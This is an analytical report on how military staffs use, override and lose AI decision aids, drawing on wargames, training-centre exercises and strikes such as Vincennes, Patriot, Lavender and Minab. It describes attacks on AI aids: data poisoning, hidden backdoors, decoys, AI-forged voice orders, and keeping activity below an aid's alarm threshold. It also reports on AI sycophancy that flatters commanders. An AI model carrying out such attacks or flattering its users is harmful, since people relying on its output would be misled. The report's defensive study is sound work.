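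An officer can often override the aid faster by taking its next option instead of writing a new plan. If the aid's first plan uses an infrared weapon in cloudy weather, its second may use radar, and switching takes seconds instead of 19 minutes. This works when the fault is in the plan, but faulty data may put the same false position into all ten options, and the officer then needs a plan from another source. A staff should therefore check whether the fault is in the plan or the data before rejecting a plan.

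Accepting plans unread lets bad ones through and also makes the rest harder to adapt. A staff that doesn't know why a plan sends the tankers north can't change it when the northern route closes. Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to stop using AI whenever it erodes their understanding of the plan, until they have recovered that understanding. During a battle, this could mean giving up plans that are twice as likely to work. Their rule is easier to follow in training, or in the hours before an operation, when a staff has time to reconstruct a plan by hand.

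Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the unit that hosted the 2025 DASH experiments, told SIGNAL Media that a human would always make the final decision. He also said that available decisions were growing in number and coming faster, which would leave that person less time for each.

### No reported attacks on the AI

None of the published accounts describes anyone attacking the AI, feeding it spoofed data or switching it off in the middle of play.

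| Event | Closest it came to interference |
|---|---|
| War College, 1 July 2025 | Nothing comparable |
| War College, 18 July 2025 | Organisers discouraged use of Donovan at the outset |
| Staff college, 12 November 2025 | Other groups played without AI |
| Staff college, second experiment | Officers weakened the simulated air and artillery support |
| Frontlines of Rasputitsa, 28 November 2025 | Nothing comparable |
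| DASH 1 | The staff did a first run without AI |
| DASH 2 | Crews also worked without AI, for comparison |
| DASH 3 | Organisers announced weather problems by hand |
| MASH | Operators looked for faults in the AI's reasoning |

Working without AI from the start is much easier than losing it partway through. A crew that has been tracking its aircraft by hand knows where they are, but if an aid fails after half an hour, the crew has to reconstruct that picture during the battle, and some of its members may have stopped following the details. The baseline runs in DASH, which began without AI, therefore don't show how well a crew would switch to manual work after losing its aid.

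Wilcox and Metcalf describe jamming only in the fictional story that opens their article. An AI recommends that a lieutenant colonel authorise fire against a swarm of drones over the Baltic. She tries to reach a ground unit that could confirm the threat, but the enemy has jammed communications in its area, while the AI still works. This would make a useful wargame, because an enemy who understood the staff's procedures might leave the aid alone and cut off the source that could contradict it.

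### Designing a wargame that measures overrides

Scale AI, the company that makes Donovan, describes current experiments in AI wargaming as "weakly instrumented", with too little comparative evidence. The company would profit if the military did more of this work, but the events described here support the criticism. Some Chinese military writers have proposed scoring overrides of AI advice in wargames. To do that properly, organisers need to know which advice was sound, and a referee other than the AI under test has to judge the results.

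For each important recommendation, the organisers could record:

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The officer's own choice before seeing the advice | Whether the advice changed the decision |
| Whether the advice was sound, and whether an enemy had corrupted it | Whether the officer should have accepted it |
| Whether the officer accepted, checked or overrode it, or abandoned the aid, and how quickly | Whether the response suited the problem and came in time |
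| Which source the officer checked | Whether the source was independent of the aid |
| Who first raised a doubt, and whether the commander heard it | Whether the staff lost a warning that one member had given |
| What replaced the rejected advice | Whether the override improved the result |

On 18 July, such a record would have shown who first noticed the resource problem and how long the team took to act on it. It would also have shown whether the remark "The machine said it was okay" prolonged the delay or was only made in passing.

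Referees can judge an override in a wargame by replaying the decision, which is impossible in war. After the game, they can return to the moment of the override and play out both the AI's rejected plan and the officer's replacement, several times each if chance affects the results. If the rejected plan succeeds in eight of ten runs and the replacement in five, the officer probably made a mistake, even if the replacement succeeded in the original game.

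The organisers should also distinguish between participants rejecting the AI's advice and never reading it. In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) tested an AI assistant on ten employees of a defence company, none of whom reported military experience. Each protected a simulated site from intruders and other threats, with and without the AI, at a slow pace and a fast one. The researchers varied the order of these conditions, tracked participants' eye movements, and measured workload and trust. The AI's suggestions were credible but didn't measurably improve results. Participants engaged with it relatively little and found it distracting, especially when they were busy.

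The study tested ten civilians, so it could have missed a moderate benefit, and its models are now old. Its methods would still be useful in a wargame. If an officer leaves a recommendation unopened, a simple log might record an override, while an eye tracker would show that the officer never looked at it. An officer who wrongly overrides the aid needs better judgement, but one who never looks at the recommendation needs a better display or less work.

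Staffs should face an aid that works, an aid with corrupted data and an aid that disappears during play, without knowing which to expect. A human opponent with a limited number of attacks should choose when to use them. The periods without an attack would show when staffs override the aid needlessly. In September 2025, NATO's Mountain Warfare Centre of Excellence had staffs replay one historical scenario with and without a chatbot, and found that the AI significantly improved results. But the centre's *Multidomain Operations Wargame Supported by Generative AI* suggests that the runs without AI came first, so players may have done better the second time partly because they knew the scenario. Half of the staffs should therefore start with the AI and half without it.

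War on the Rocks argues that a wargame is valuable for what players decide and also for how and why they decide it, which the debrief after the game brings out. Organisers should check players' memories against recordings, as with the airline pilots.

The Air Force already has some of the necessary equipment. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that at a later DASH experiment in 2026, software from the service's research laboratory assessed each run as it happened and showed crews and developers how the decision process had gone. Recording which advice was sound and which was not would be a modest extension of that software.

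Finding enough staffs would be harder. Suppose 60% of untrained staffs accept a spoofed plan, and training reduces this to 30%. An experiment with one spoofed plan per staff would need about 42 staffs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even that large an improvement. The November wargame had two staff groups using AI. Using several spoofed plans per game would reduce the number of staffs needed, but not in proportion, because a staff that catches one deception will be looking for the next. A staff college that runs the same exercise for many groups each year could build up the numbers over several classes if it kept the scenario secret from later students and used the same version of the aid throughout.

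## Field exercises with jamming, decoys and forged orders

Nobody attacked the AI in the published wargames. Field exercises do include an opponent who jams real radios, sets out decoys and forges orders, but that opponent usually targets radio networks and the people who use them. Published accounts seldom mention an AI decision aid among the targets.

### Jamming and forgery in the Mojave Desert

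US Army brigades train at the National Training Center in the Mojave Desert against the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, the centre's resident opposing force. The regiment uses real jamming, though its gunfire is simulated. Breaking Defense's *‘California jammin’*, based on interviews with current and former members of the regiment, describes equipment ranging from backpack jammers to copies of powerful Russian systems. The regiment still can't completely cut off a visiting brigade, because battalion headquarters and above are getting a satellite radio that is very hard to jam, and smaller units can usually switch to a backup.

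The regiment also looks for the frequencies that visitors use to control their drones, then watches the video. Inexperienced operators who don't know this is possible leave their own GPS coordinates on the display, so the regiment hits them with a simulated precision strike.

The regiment uses generative AI for forgery. It has produced memes, written operation orders and fake spoken orders in the voices of the visiting commanders. To imitate the voices, it trains software on online videos of the commanders' speeches and ceremonies. "We've tested it successfully here," said Colonel Kevin Black, the regiment's commander at the time. That could mean that visiting soldiers obeyed a forged order, or only that the voice was convincing. Breaking Defense doesn't describe a unit moving because of a forged order, or report how many forgeries the visitors caught.

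The enemy uses AI in these attacks against visitors who work mostly with radios and a digital map. The attacks still matter for AI aids, because an aid that reads a brigade's message traffic might plan the next day's fuel deliveries around a forged order.

### Falling back on the PACE plan

The Army prepares for jamming with a PACE plan, a ranked list of four ways to communicate: primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. A brigade might list its data network first, then text chat by satellite, then voice radio, then a courier. If the enemy jams the data network, everyone moves to chat, and so on down the list.

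Visiting units that fall back this way can still talk, but they lose the coloured map that showed them the battle almost instantly. They have to rely on crackling radio calls or short text messages instead. Captain Jonathan Maher, a former deputy commander of the squadron that runs most of the regiment's electronic warfare, said that messages between higher and lower levels then take longer, and that the slower reactions give his side an advantage. Companies move without coordinating, and the regiment destroys them one at a time.

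An AI aid would probably degrade before the radios do. Text chat can't carry drone video, so a brigade that has dropped to the second communication method on its list may already have an aid working from old pictures. Its officers should know in advance which of the aid's functions will still work at each step down the list, and at which step to stop using the aid.

A PACE plan protects a unit against losing a link but not against false orders, because all four methods can carry them. Falling back to a noisy radio could make forgery easier, because listeners can't see which account sent the message and have trouble telling a real voice from an imitation. An enemy could therefore jam the data network and then radio a false order, although Breaking Defense doesn't report that the regiment has combined the two. Armies have long checked callers by asking for a reply from a secret code table.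 This also helps against software trained to copy a commander's voice from speeches, because the speeches don't contain the code.

### Why the opposing force copes better

According to Breaking Defense, the regiment's biggest advantage is constant practice. Captain Jake Thomas, who runs its information warfare section, has spent seven years there and fights eight to ten simulated battles a year. The Army couldn't give every brigade that much practice. The regiment also knows the terrain and has more jammers and drones than a typical brigade, though fewer armoured vehicles.

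Other units could copy some of its habits more cheaply. The regiment has the same digital maps as the rest of the Army, but it always sends information over its primary, alternate, contingency and emergency networks at once, rather than waiting for one to fail. If jamming blocked each network half the time, independently of the others, an order sent over all four would get through 94% of the time, compared with 50% over one, and nobody would lose minutes finding out which network was down.

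Sending several copies could also help expose forgeries, since an enemy who has broken into one network can deliver a false order only on that one. But an order that arrives on only one network is less suspicious when jamming is heavy. If each network works 90% of the time, a genuine order will almost never arrive on only one of the four. If each works half the time, about a quarter of the genuine orders that arrive will do so on only one.

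Black also lets junior leaders decide when to switch networks, so a troop commander, who leads a company-sized cavalry unit, doesn't wait for approval from above or for technicians to restore the link. This requires combat officers who understand their radios, and Thomas, a former infantryman, says many don't. Signals soldiers may know the equipment well but not how it fits into the battle plan. Thomas describes the job of bridging the two as a steep learning curve.

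The evidence that delegation helps comes from a commander who believes in it, and the regiment's practice and equipment would give it an edge even without delegation. Delegation also suits jamming better than spoofing. A troop commander can hear that a radio is jammed, but a false enemy position on a shared map looks normal from inside one vehicle. The first person to notice may be someone at headquarters who sees that two troops have reported the same column in different places. Junior leaders could decide when to work without an AI aid, but they would need a quick way to warn everyone else, and headquarters would need a quick way to warn them.

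### The decoys at Zhurihe

Decoys have become more valuable as armies have learned to shoot faster, because an army that strikes within minutes has little time to check whether the target is real. In *Like Moths to a False Flame*, the US Army captain Paul Dolan (2025) observes that detection in Ukraine often leads to immediate attack, and concludes that units need to practise deception.

China has built training centres much like the American one. Its army, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), has used opposing forces in some form since 1975 and greatly expanded them from 2014, according to T2COM (2026), the US Army command responsible for training. The enemy side is called "Blue" because the PLA grew out of the Red Army. Tearline's *Infrastructure Developments for Training China's Army* describes a permanent Blue Force that fights visiting Red units at Zhurihe in Inner Mongolia, the main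 joint training centre.

Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, by Singer and Graham (November 2025), describes a night exercise in China. Blue fired on Red's artillery and appeared to destroy some of its batteries, then began to move its own guns before Red could fire back. The controllers stopped the exercise and announced that Red had already destroyed more than half of Blue's firing units. The Red commander explained afterwards that he had filled the range with decoy guns and "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of units and troops. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting had identified the decoys as targets, and Blue had revealed its own guns' positions by firing at them.

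The exercise shows that a battery that fires at a decoy also reveals itself to real guns that are still intact, a risk that is easy to leave out of the decision to fire. Suppose that sparing a real enemy gun is four times as bad as wasting a salvo on a decoy. Under the threshold rule, Blue should fire if a label is more than 20% likely to be right. If the risk of exposure makes firing at a decoy four times as bad as before, the threshold rises to 50%. Blue's officers had to judge both how likely the guns were to be real and what would happen to their own batteries if the guns were decoys.

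Defense One gives no date for the exercise and doesn't explain what the AI contributed. Officers working from the same images without AI might have shot at the same decoys. The article also doesn't report whether anyone in Blue doubted the targets or had time to check them.

The referees' rules can also matter a great deal at Zhurihe. Popular Science's *Stride 2015* (2015) reported that the referees told Blue where the visitors were and gave it airstrikes and the occasional nuclear strike. Only one visiting brigade beat Blue in 2014, and it lost half its force. The rules had presumably changed by the night of the decoys, because Blue would otherwise have known which guns were real.

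Chinese units have practised against decoys and jamming in other exercises. Defense One reports that in August 2023 an air force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to its drills, which its pilots had to tell apart. CGTN's *No preset plans* (2026) describes an exercise in which fighter jets flew over a desert without a set plan while commanders introduced jamming and radar suppression as the exercise went on. The short report, from China's state broadcaster, doesn't mention an AI aid. The drone pilots were learning to recognise decoys themselves, which is useful for checking an AI aid but differs from learning when to reject the aid's labels.

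### Attacks on data, algorithms and computing power

Chinese military writers call what Red did at Zhurihe "counter-AI warfare". In May 2025, PLA Daily, the Chinese military's official newspaper, divided it into attacks on data, algorithms and computing power, and argued that the surest way to defeat an enemy's AI is to attack all three at once. CNA (2021), an American research organisation, found that Chinese military writers emphasise the same three elements when describing their own AI in what they call intelligent warfare.

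Attacks on data change what the AI receives. Defense One's account of the PLA Daily article includes junk data, corrupted training examples, and coatings and emitters that make one vehicle look like another to cameras, radar and heat sensors. Some devices imitate the vibration of another vehicle's engine. Attacks on algorithms exploit weaknesses in how the software reasons, for example with inputs that send it into a long, useless search. Attacks on computing power can be "hard", such as a missile or cyber strike on a data centre, or "soft", such as a flood of electromagnetic noise that ties up the computers.

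The categories overlap. A 2024 study by PLA researchers, also described by Defense One, lists data pollution and hidden backdoors among its soft techniques. An officer on the receiving end may care less about the category than about what shows on the screen, which follows roughly from how each attack works:

| Attack | What the officer might notice |
|---|---|
| A truck imitates a missile launcher | Nothing unusual, only a wrong label |
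| Planted training examples hide one type of vehicle | Nothing, because no label appears |
| Crafted inputs cause a useless search | Slow answers, or attention drawn to an empty area |
| Electromagnetic noise floods the sensors | Late updates and a great many alerts |
| A missile destroys the data centre | The aid stops |

The idea also appears outside China. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) argues that the United States should secretly corrupt the data of its adversaries' AI. In Taiwan, 張's naval journal article *淺談中共「兵棋推演變革」* urges the navy to use polluted data and decoys against the AI that China uses to simulate battles and support decisions.

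These are proposals, and attacking an AI may be harder than the writers suggest. When DARPA announced SABER, most demonstrations of such attacks had taken place in laboratories. Decoys and jamming are the only methods in the Chinese scheme that the exercises show in use. Both are older than AI and require no knowledge of the enemy's software.

### When the aid still seems to work

An exercise that only switches the aid off prepares officers for the easier case, because a frozen screen is obvious while a corrupted aid may appear to work normally.

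Jacob Simpson, writing in The Forge in 2020, explained how an attacker might keep a decision aid from raising an alarm. Suppose an enemy's software counts Australian transport flights and treats a sudden rise as a sign of attack. If Australia learned the software's threshold, it could keep its flights just below it. It could also change the software's baseline, as some computer intruders do by increasing their activity so slowly that a security program adjusts to it.

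A hypothetical example shows how an enemy might avoid detection by increasing its activity gradually. An aid gives a warning when a day's flights exceed the average of the previous 30 days by 25%. If the enemy increases its flights by 1% a day, each day's total is only about 16% above that average, so the aid never gives a warning, even though traffic doubles in 70 days. An officer who compared this week with the same week last year would see the increase. A technician who inspected the aid would find no fault, because nothing in it has broken.

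Simpson mainly wanted to make the enemy stop trusting its own AI. He thought one successful deception might do this permanently, because commanders would second-guess every later prediction and eventually stop using the system. In the Berlin experiments, students' trust gradually recovered after an early error, which gives some reason to doubt that the effect would be permanent. But those students lost nothing when the aid was wrong. A commander who had lost half the artillery to decoys might take much longer to trust the aid again, and could then reject good advice that would have saved the rest.

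After a deception like the one at Zhurihe, controllers at a training centre could restore accurate data, tell the staff what had happened, and record how long the staff took to use the aid's good advice again. The Zhurihe exercise left out this part of the officer's job because the controllers stopped it when the trap was revealed.

### What PLA Daily wants commanders to practise

PLA Daily has also written about protecting Chinese commanders from their own AI. Its editors check that articles agree with military and party positions, according to the translator's notes to *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, an article from the newspaper's long-running column on this kind of warfare. Its articles therefore show which ideas the leadership permits, but they are poor evidence of what units do.

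In April 2025, according to Defense One, the newspaper warned that commanders can become dependent on technology and that AI can amplify biases in its training data. It recommended training commanders to judge when to trust an AI and when to overrule it. The training would include simulations with deception and human-machine wargames in which operators practise spotting and overriding bad advice. A later commentary proposed that instructors watch when officers override a wrong algorithm and have them explain why.

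Instructors should ask officers to explain their overrides, because an override can be right by luck, as when an officer rejects everything the aid proposes. If the officer says, "The guns have been in the open for two days and nobody has supplied them," the instructor learns that the officer looked for something a decoy would get wrong. Instructors need to ask at the time, since later memories of what an officer saw can be unreliable. They should also ask after some decisions to accept advice, or officers will soon realise that being questioned means the advice was wrong.

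The same commentary calls for "cognitive consistency" between the operator and the tool. This could mean that each can follow the other's reasoning, which should make errors easier to notice. But if it means that they should reach the same conclusions, it could cause AI sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear. PLA Daily warned about this problem in June 2026.

Liu, in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, reports that the newspaper called AI sycophancy a "severe threat" and traced it to how developers train models and to user feedback. A model that learns from people's approval may learn to agree with them, even when they are plainly wrong. In a headquarters, it could support a choice the commander had already made and leave out the alternatives. An enemy could exploit this without touching the software, by deceiving the commander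 and letting the aid supply arguments for the mistaken choice.

Officers could test an aid for flattery in a few minutes by giving it the same reports twice, saying once that the commander prefers the northern route and once the southern. If the recommendation changes to match, it reflects the commander's preference rather than the evidence. Staffs could also ask for the aid's assessment before the commander has expressed a view, though if the aid reads all the headquarters' messages, its input may already include signs of what the commander prefers.

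These worries predate the 2025 articles. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) reviewed about 370 PLA Daily articles on military theory from 2023 and found that 132 discussed military AI. Some of them pointed out that enemy deception mixes false data with true data, and that the mixture is hard to verify. Takagi, a Japanese colonel, concluded that the PLA is well aware of AI's limits and is betting on it anyway. The newspaper's later coverage fits this conclusion. At the end of 2024, it insisted that AI must remain "a tool guided by human judgment" (quoted in The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*, 2025). After the attack on Iran, it urged the PLA to adopt AI faster (Liu, *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*).

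Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, counted the newspaper's articles stating that the human commander has the final decision over AI. These rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, but articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period, so most of the increase reflects growing coverage of the subject. Lim sorted the articles by keyword, and the counts don't measure whether anyone acts on the statement.

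The training that PLA Daily reports from an actual unit can be much more modest. 何 and 陈 (2026), in *莫让“AI帮手”成泄密缺口* ("Don't let the 'AI helper' become a leak"), describe how an armed police unit in Guangxi teaches its members to use AI. A soldier who wanted to improve his fitness was about to type the unit's training standards and grading rules into a commercial app when his platoon leader stopped him. The unit has since given out cards listing ten things to think about before using AI and ten to look at before entering anything. The lessons are about keeping secrets. The soldier follows the app's advice on running, and the article doesn't mention teaching him to question it.

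| Reported as done in China | Urged in PLA Daily |
|---|---|
| Decoys drew AI-assisted fire at Zhurihe | Attack an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power together |
| Drone pilots sorted real targets from fake ones | Add deception to commanders' simulations |
| Fighter crews flew under jamming introduced without warning | Have officers override wrong advice in wargames and explain why |
| A police unit taught members what not to tell an AI | Guard against AI that flatters commanders |

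Defense One says that Chinese leaders are already "drilling their own teams to spot when their own machines are wrong". Most of the article's evidence for this falls in the second column. The drone regiment comes closest, but its reported task was to identify the targets, not to judge an AI's advice about them.

### How often do officers catch the deception?

Neither Breaking Defense nor Defense One gives a figure for how often officers noticed the deception. The training centres could produce one by recording who believed each forged order or decoy, who checked, and how long it took.

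Those scoring an exercise would also have to count the genuine orders that soldiers doubted. Suppose a brigade receives 500 orders, ten of them forged, and confirms each one with a two-minute call. It would probably catch most of the forgeries, but it would spend nearly 17 hours on calls. If it confirmed only the 50 orders that would move a unit or open fire, the calls would take 100 minutes, and the forgeries it missed would do less harm. A score that counted only the forgeries caught would favour confirming every order, even though the opposing force might defeat the brigade while it was making the calls.

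Defense One recommends giving American opposing forces AI-enabled reconnaissance and deception equipment and including real and fake targets in every major exercise. This would create more chances to measure detection. The test would be fairer if the visiting brigade brought the AI aid it expects to use in war, because the opposing force could then see which deceptions get past the aid, the officer, or both.

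Published results would still need to be read with care, because the people describing these exercises often have a stake in them. The Red commander at Zhurihe was explaining his own victory, and the American officers were describing the success of their own regiment. In China, results may also be fabricated, which is a more serious problem. Lim notes that disciplinary rules issued at the end of 2025 warned the military against "fabricated training results", which suggests that the leadership thinks units are reporting them.

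False reports of this kind could also corrupt an AI aid without an enemy's help. Lim argues that an aid that relies on units' reports of readiness and supplies will take in any exaggerations, while one that relies on sensors is much less exposed. A commander might check every drone image for decoys and still attack with a battalion that has half the ammunition it reported. A deception exercise that takes the unit's own reports as true would miss this problem. In roughly 57,000 PLA Daily articles on AI, command or party control, Lim found none that connected units' false reporting under political pressure with the data that military AI would use. The newspaper may be unable to print the connection even if officers have noticed it.

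## Accidents and errors in war

The US military's own faulty data contributed to a disaster in February 2026, when the United States struck a school in Minab, Iran, that the data still listed as part of a naval base. Four other cases, from 1988 to 2026, show how people used information from a military computer system when lives depended on it. The two oldest involved the cruiser Vincennes and the Patriot missile batteries, whose software followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. These two cases are still useful because the software classified objects for people who had very little time to judge, and because official investigators published detailed findings about what those people did.

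### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter coming to attack. They were using Aegis, a combat system that merges radar tracks into one picture and guides missiles.

The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had recorded the airliner climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor and sending a civilian identification code. Crew members told their captain that it was descending and had sent a military code associated with F-14s. Aegis did carry the track as "unknown, assumed enemy", but the crew used that category for any unidentified aircraft leaving Iran. A person, not Aegis, identified the aircraft as an F-14. Writers often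 describe the incident as a case of trusting a computer, which is nearly the reverse of what the investigation found. In *Wired for War* (2009), for example, Peter Singer wrote that the crew believed the computer over hard data showing that the aircraft wasn't a fighter.

The investigators thought the military code had come from another aircraft. The operator had probably left the identification equipment set to the airport's distance while the airliner flew on, so the equipment could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Once one person had reported an F-14, others interpreted later information to fit that report, which the investigators called "scenario fulfilment".

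The crew had reasons to expect an attack. They knew that Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. The airliner had left 27 minutes late, so a sailor who looked for it in the timetable found no match. It also didn't answer the ship's radio warnings, most of which went out on a military frequency that airliners can't receive. The captain, Will Rogers, had less than four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

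Aegis had the aircraft's correct altitude, but its displays made the figure hard to use. The large screens in front of the captain didn't show it. An operator had to read the altitude on a smaller display, remember it, and compare it with the next reading to see whether the aircraft was climbing. The Pentagon's review recommended making altitude easier to see.

Commander David Carlson, on the nearby frigate Sides, followed the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat. His ship wasn't in a gun battle, so comparing the two crews isn't fair, but his judgment shows that an officer could reach the right answer with the information available.

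In the Aegis case, the crew acted against the system's data because they misread or misremembered it. Nobody saw the rising altitude and decided that the computer was wrong. Kahn and colleagues, in their 2024 study of automation bias, treat the case as a harmful bias against automation, which is right about the outcome but doesn't explain the crew's error. Teaching the crew to trust Aegis more would not have been enough, because they needed to read the display again.

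The Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which began in 1990 and studied air-defence teams in simulators. In one method it produced, officers assumed their assessment was wrong and looked for another explanation for the same evidence, much like a premortem. In small trials, officers trained this way identified more of the conflicting evidence. The trials measured how officers reasoned in a simulator, so they can't show how many shootdowns the training has prevented.

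Aegis crews have made serious identification errors since 1988. In December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg fired at two US Navy Super Hornets in the Red Sea within about a minute, hitting one of them. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the first clear warning from outside the cruiser came from a legal officer elsewhere in the strike group. The officer noticed "blue tracks", which mark friendly forces, on a contact that others were treating as an incoming cruise missile. As in 1988, someone could see the correct information, but the crew still fired.

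### Patriot, 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that detects and classifies aircraft and missiles and can launch interceptors automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The first, on 23 March, was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait with a crew of two. The second, on 2 April, was a US Navy F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White.

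The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, because its flight path matched the pattern for one. The aircraft didn't answer the battery's identification signal, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery also lacked the links to headquarters that might have corrected the mistake. The battery's crew believed a missile was heading for them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

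The British board of inquiry found that the pattern was too broad, and that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited. It also criticised the crew's training, which had taught them to react quickly and trust the system but not to spot false alarms. The training had also concentrated on generic threats instead of the ones they would meet in Iraq.

In the second case, the system displayed a ballistic missile that didn't exist. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers readied for a possible shot, but the battery was in automatic mode, so they fired as soon as they were ready. The crew could therefore have lost control of the decision to fire even if they had doubted the label.

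The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later pointed out that the Patriots had rarely met the threat they were designed for. The enemy made nine ballistic-missile attacks, while the coalition flew about 41,000 aircraft sorties. If the software had mislabelled one sortie in 1,000 as a missile, it would have produced 41 false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and a "missile" label would have been right 18% of the time. At one in 10,000, it would have been right about 69% of the time. A crew that had practised mainly against real missiles would have had no reason to expect the label to be wrong so often.

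The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to software, displays and training. Crew training improved slowly. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had studied the shootdowns, was still criticising the reliance on rote drills. He wanted crews to develop enough expertise to judge the system's output, which takes much longer than learning the sequence of buttons.

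Kahn and colleagues use Patriot and Aegis to show that organisations can instil different habits. The Army's practice with Patriot favoured the machine, while the Navy's practice with Aegis favoured people. Neither was safe by itself. The Army's practice led crews to accept false labels, and the Navy's didn't stop a crew under stress from misreading correct data.

### Gaza and the 20-second approval

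In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, published an account by the journalist Yuval Abraham of an Israeli system called Lavender. Six Israeli intelligence officers had told him that it scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. At one point early in the war, it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

According to these officers, the military approved wide use of Lavender's lists after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found the system about 90% accurate. One officer described reviewing dozens of targets a day, spending 20 seconds on each and adding nothing beyond a stamp of approval. Reviewers mainly checked whether the person was a man, because the armed groups had no women in such roles.

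If the 90% accuracy rate applied to all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 of them would have been wrongly identified. Checking that a target is male would catch any women marked by mistake, but not a policeman, a relative or a man with the same name as a militant. Reviewing the whole list at 20 seconds a name would take one person about 206 hours. At ten minutes a name, it would take nearly 6,200 hours, or about 60 ten-hour days for a team of ten.

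The Israeli military disputed the account. It denied using AI to identify people as militants, described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. The two sides disagree about what the system is, but their accounts of the review could both be true, because officers under pressure can hurry through an examination that the rules require.

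The 20 seconds is how long at least one officer took to confirm a person as a target. It doesn't include the other steps in planning and approving a strike, such as estimating civilian harm. Logs of how long officers spent on each name, what they opened and how often they refused would settle much of the dispute, but the military hasn't published any. Participants in the experiment on Israeli personnel approved fewer strikes when an AI supplied the intelligence, but that result can't settle the dispute either, because the experiment didn't reproduce the pressure of that period.

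If the officers' account is accurate, they knew their aid's estimated error rate and their commanders had accepted it, so this was not a case of people misjudging how good the aid was. There is no public record of the military changing its training because of the allegations.

### Minab, 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that between 170 and 264 pupils were there and describes three missiles, though other accounts count two. After the first missile hit, the principal reportedly moved children into a prayer room and called their parents to collect them, but the second missile hit that room.

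The building was once part of the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door. Between 2013 and 2016, Iran fenced it off, removed the watchtowers and opened three public entrances. The new school had blue and pink walls and a sports field painted on the asphalt. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's target data still listed it as military. Officers at Central Command reportedly used that listing to create coordinates for the strike without checking it against current images.

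An analyst had noticed the change years earlier, recording it in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody updated the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

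Several reviewers could therefore have agreed about the building without adding new evidence, because they all began with the same listing. Just Security points out that a legal review by military lawyers could not have found the error either if it took the listing as true.

Early accounts blamed people and databases. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officials and people familiar with the bombing, who believed the compound came from a list of fixed targets the US had built up over decades. Reviewers should have confirmed each target in the last day or two before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images, but it isn't clear whether anyone did.

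Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since even an internet search could have turned up the school. That is plausible if someone had told the AI to look for signs of civilian use. An aid that relied only on the official database for a target's category would have repeated the error. Just Security raises this possibility and warns that such a tool may have given an old classification a false appearance of analytical confidence.

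The US military also has an optional process, called target vetting, for checking whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether the review included vetting. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting was a neglected career that had declined over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

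### Maven and the pace of the war

Other accounts put more blame on AI and the speed it allowed. Maven was central to how the US chose its targets in Iran. Defense One reports that Maven generates possible targets partly from military databases. According to a news report reprinted by the AI Incident Database, Central Command also used Anthropic's Claude, a large language model, to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles.

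Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder, and US forces hit more than 3,000 in the first days. The first-day figure averages about one target every 86 seconds, but it doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school, because analysts had chosen many fixed targets long before the war. A fast campaign can still take time and staff away from rechecking an old list.

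The latest findings give AI a larger role in the strike on an Iranian school than the first reports did. In March, officials thought AI was unlikely to have been a cause. In September, Bloomberg described an unreleased Pentagon review, citing officials involved in it. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), the review found that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed. Erfan adds that the military had relied on an AI targeting system for work that used to take human analysts hours, and had gutted its office for protecting civilians. The headline overstates the finding, because AI was one cause among several. *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (PressTV, 2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, also reports that US officials knew within hours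 that their own forces were responsible.

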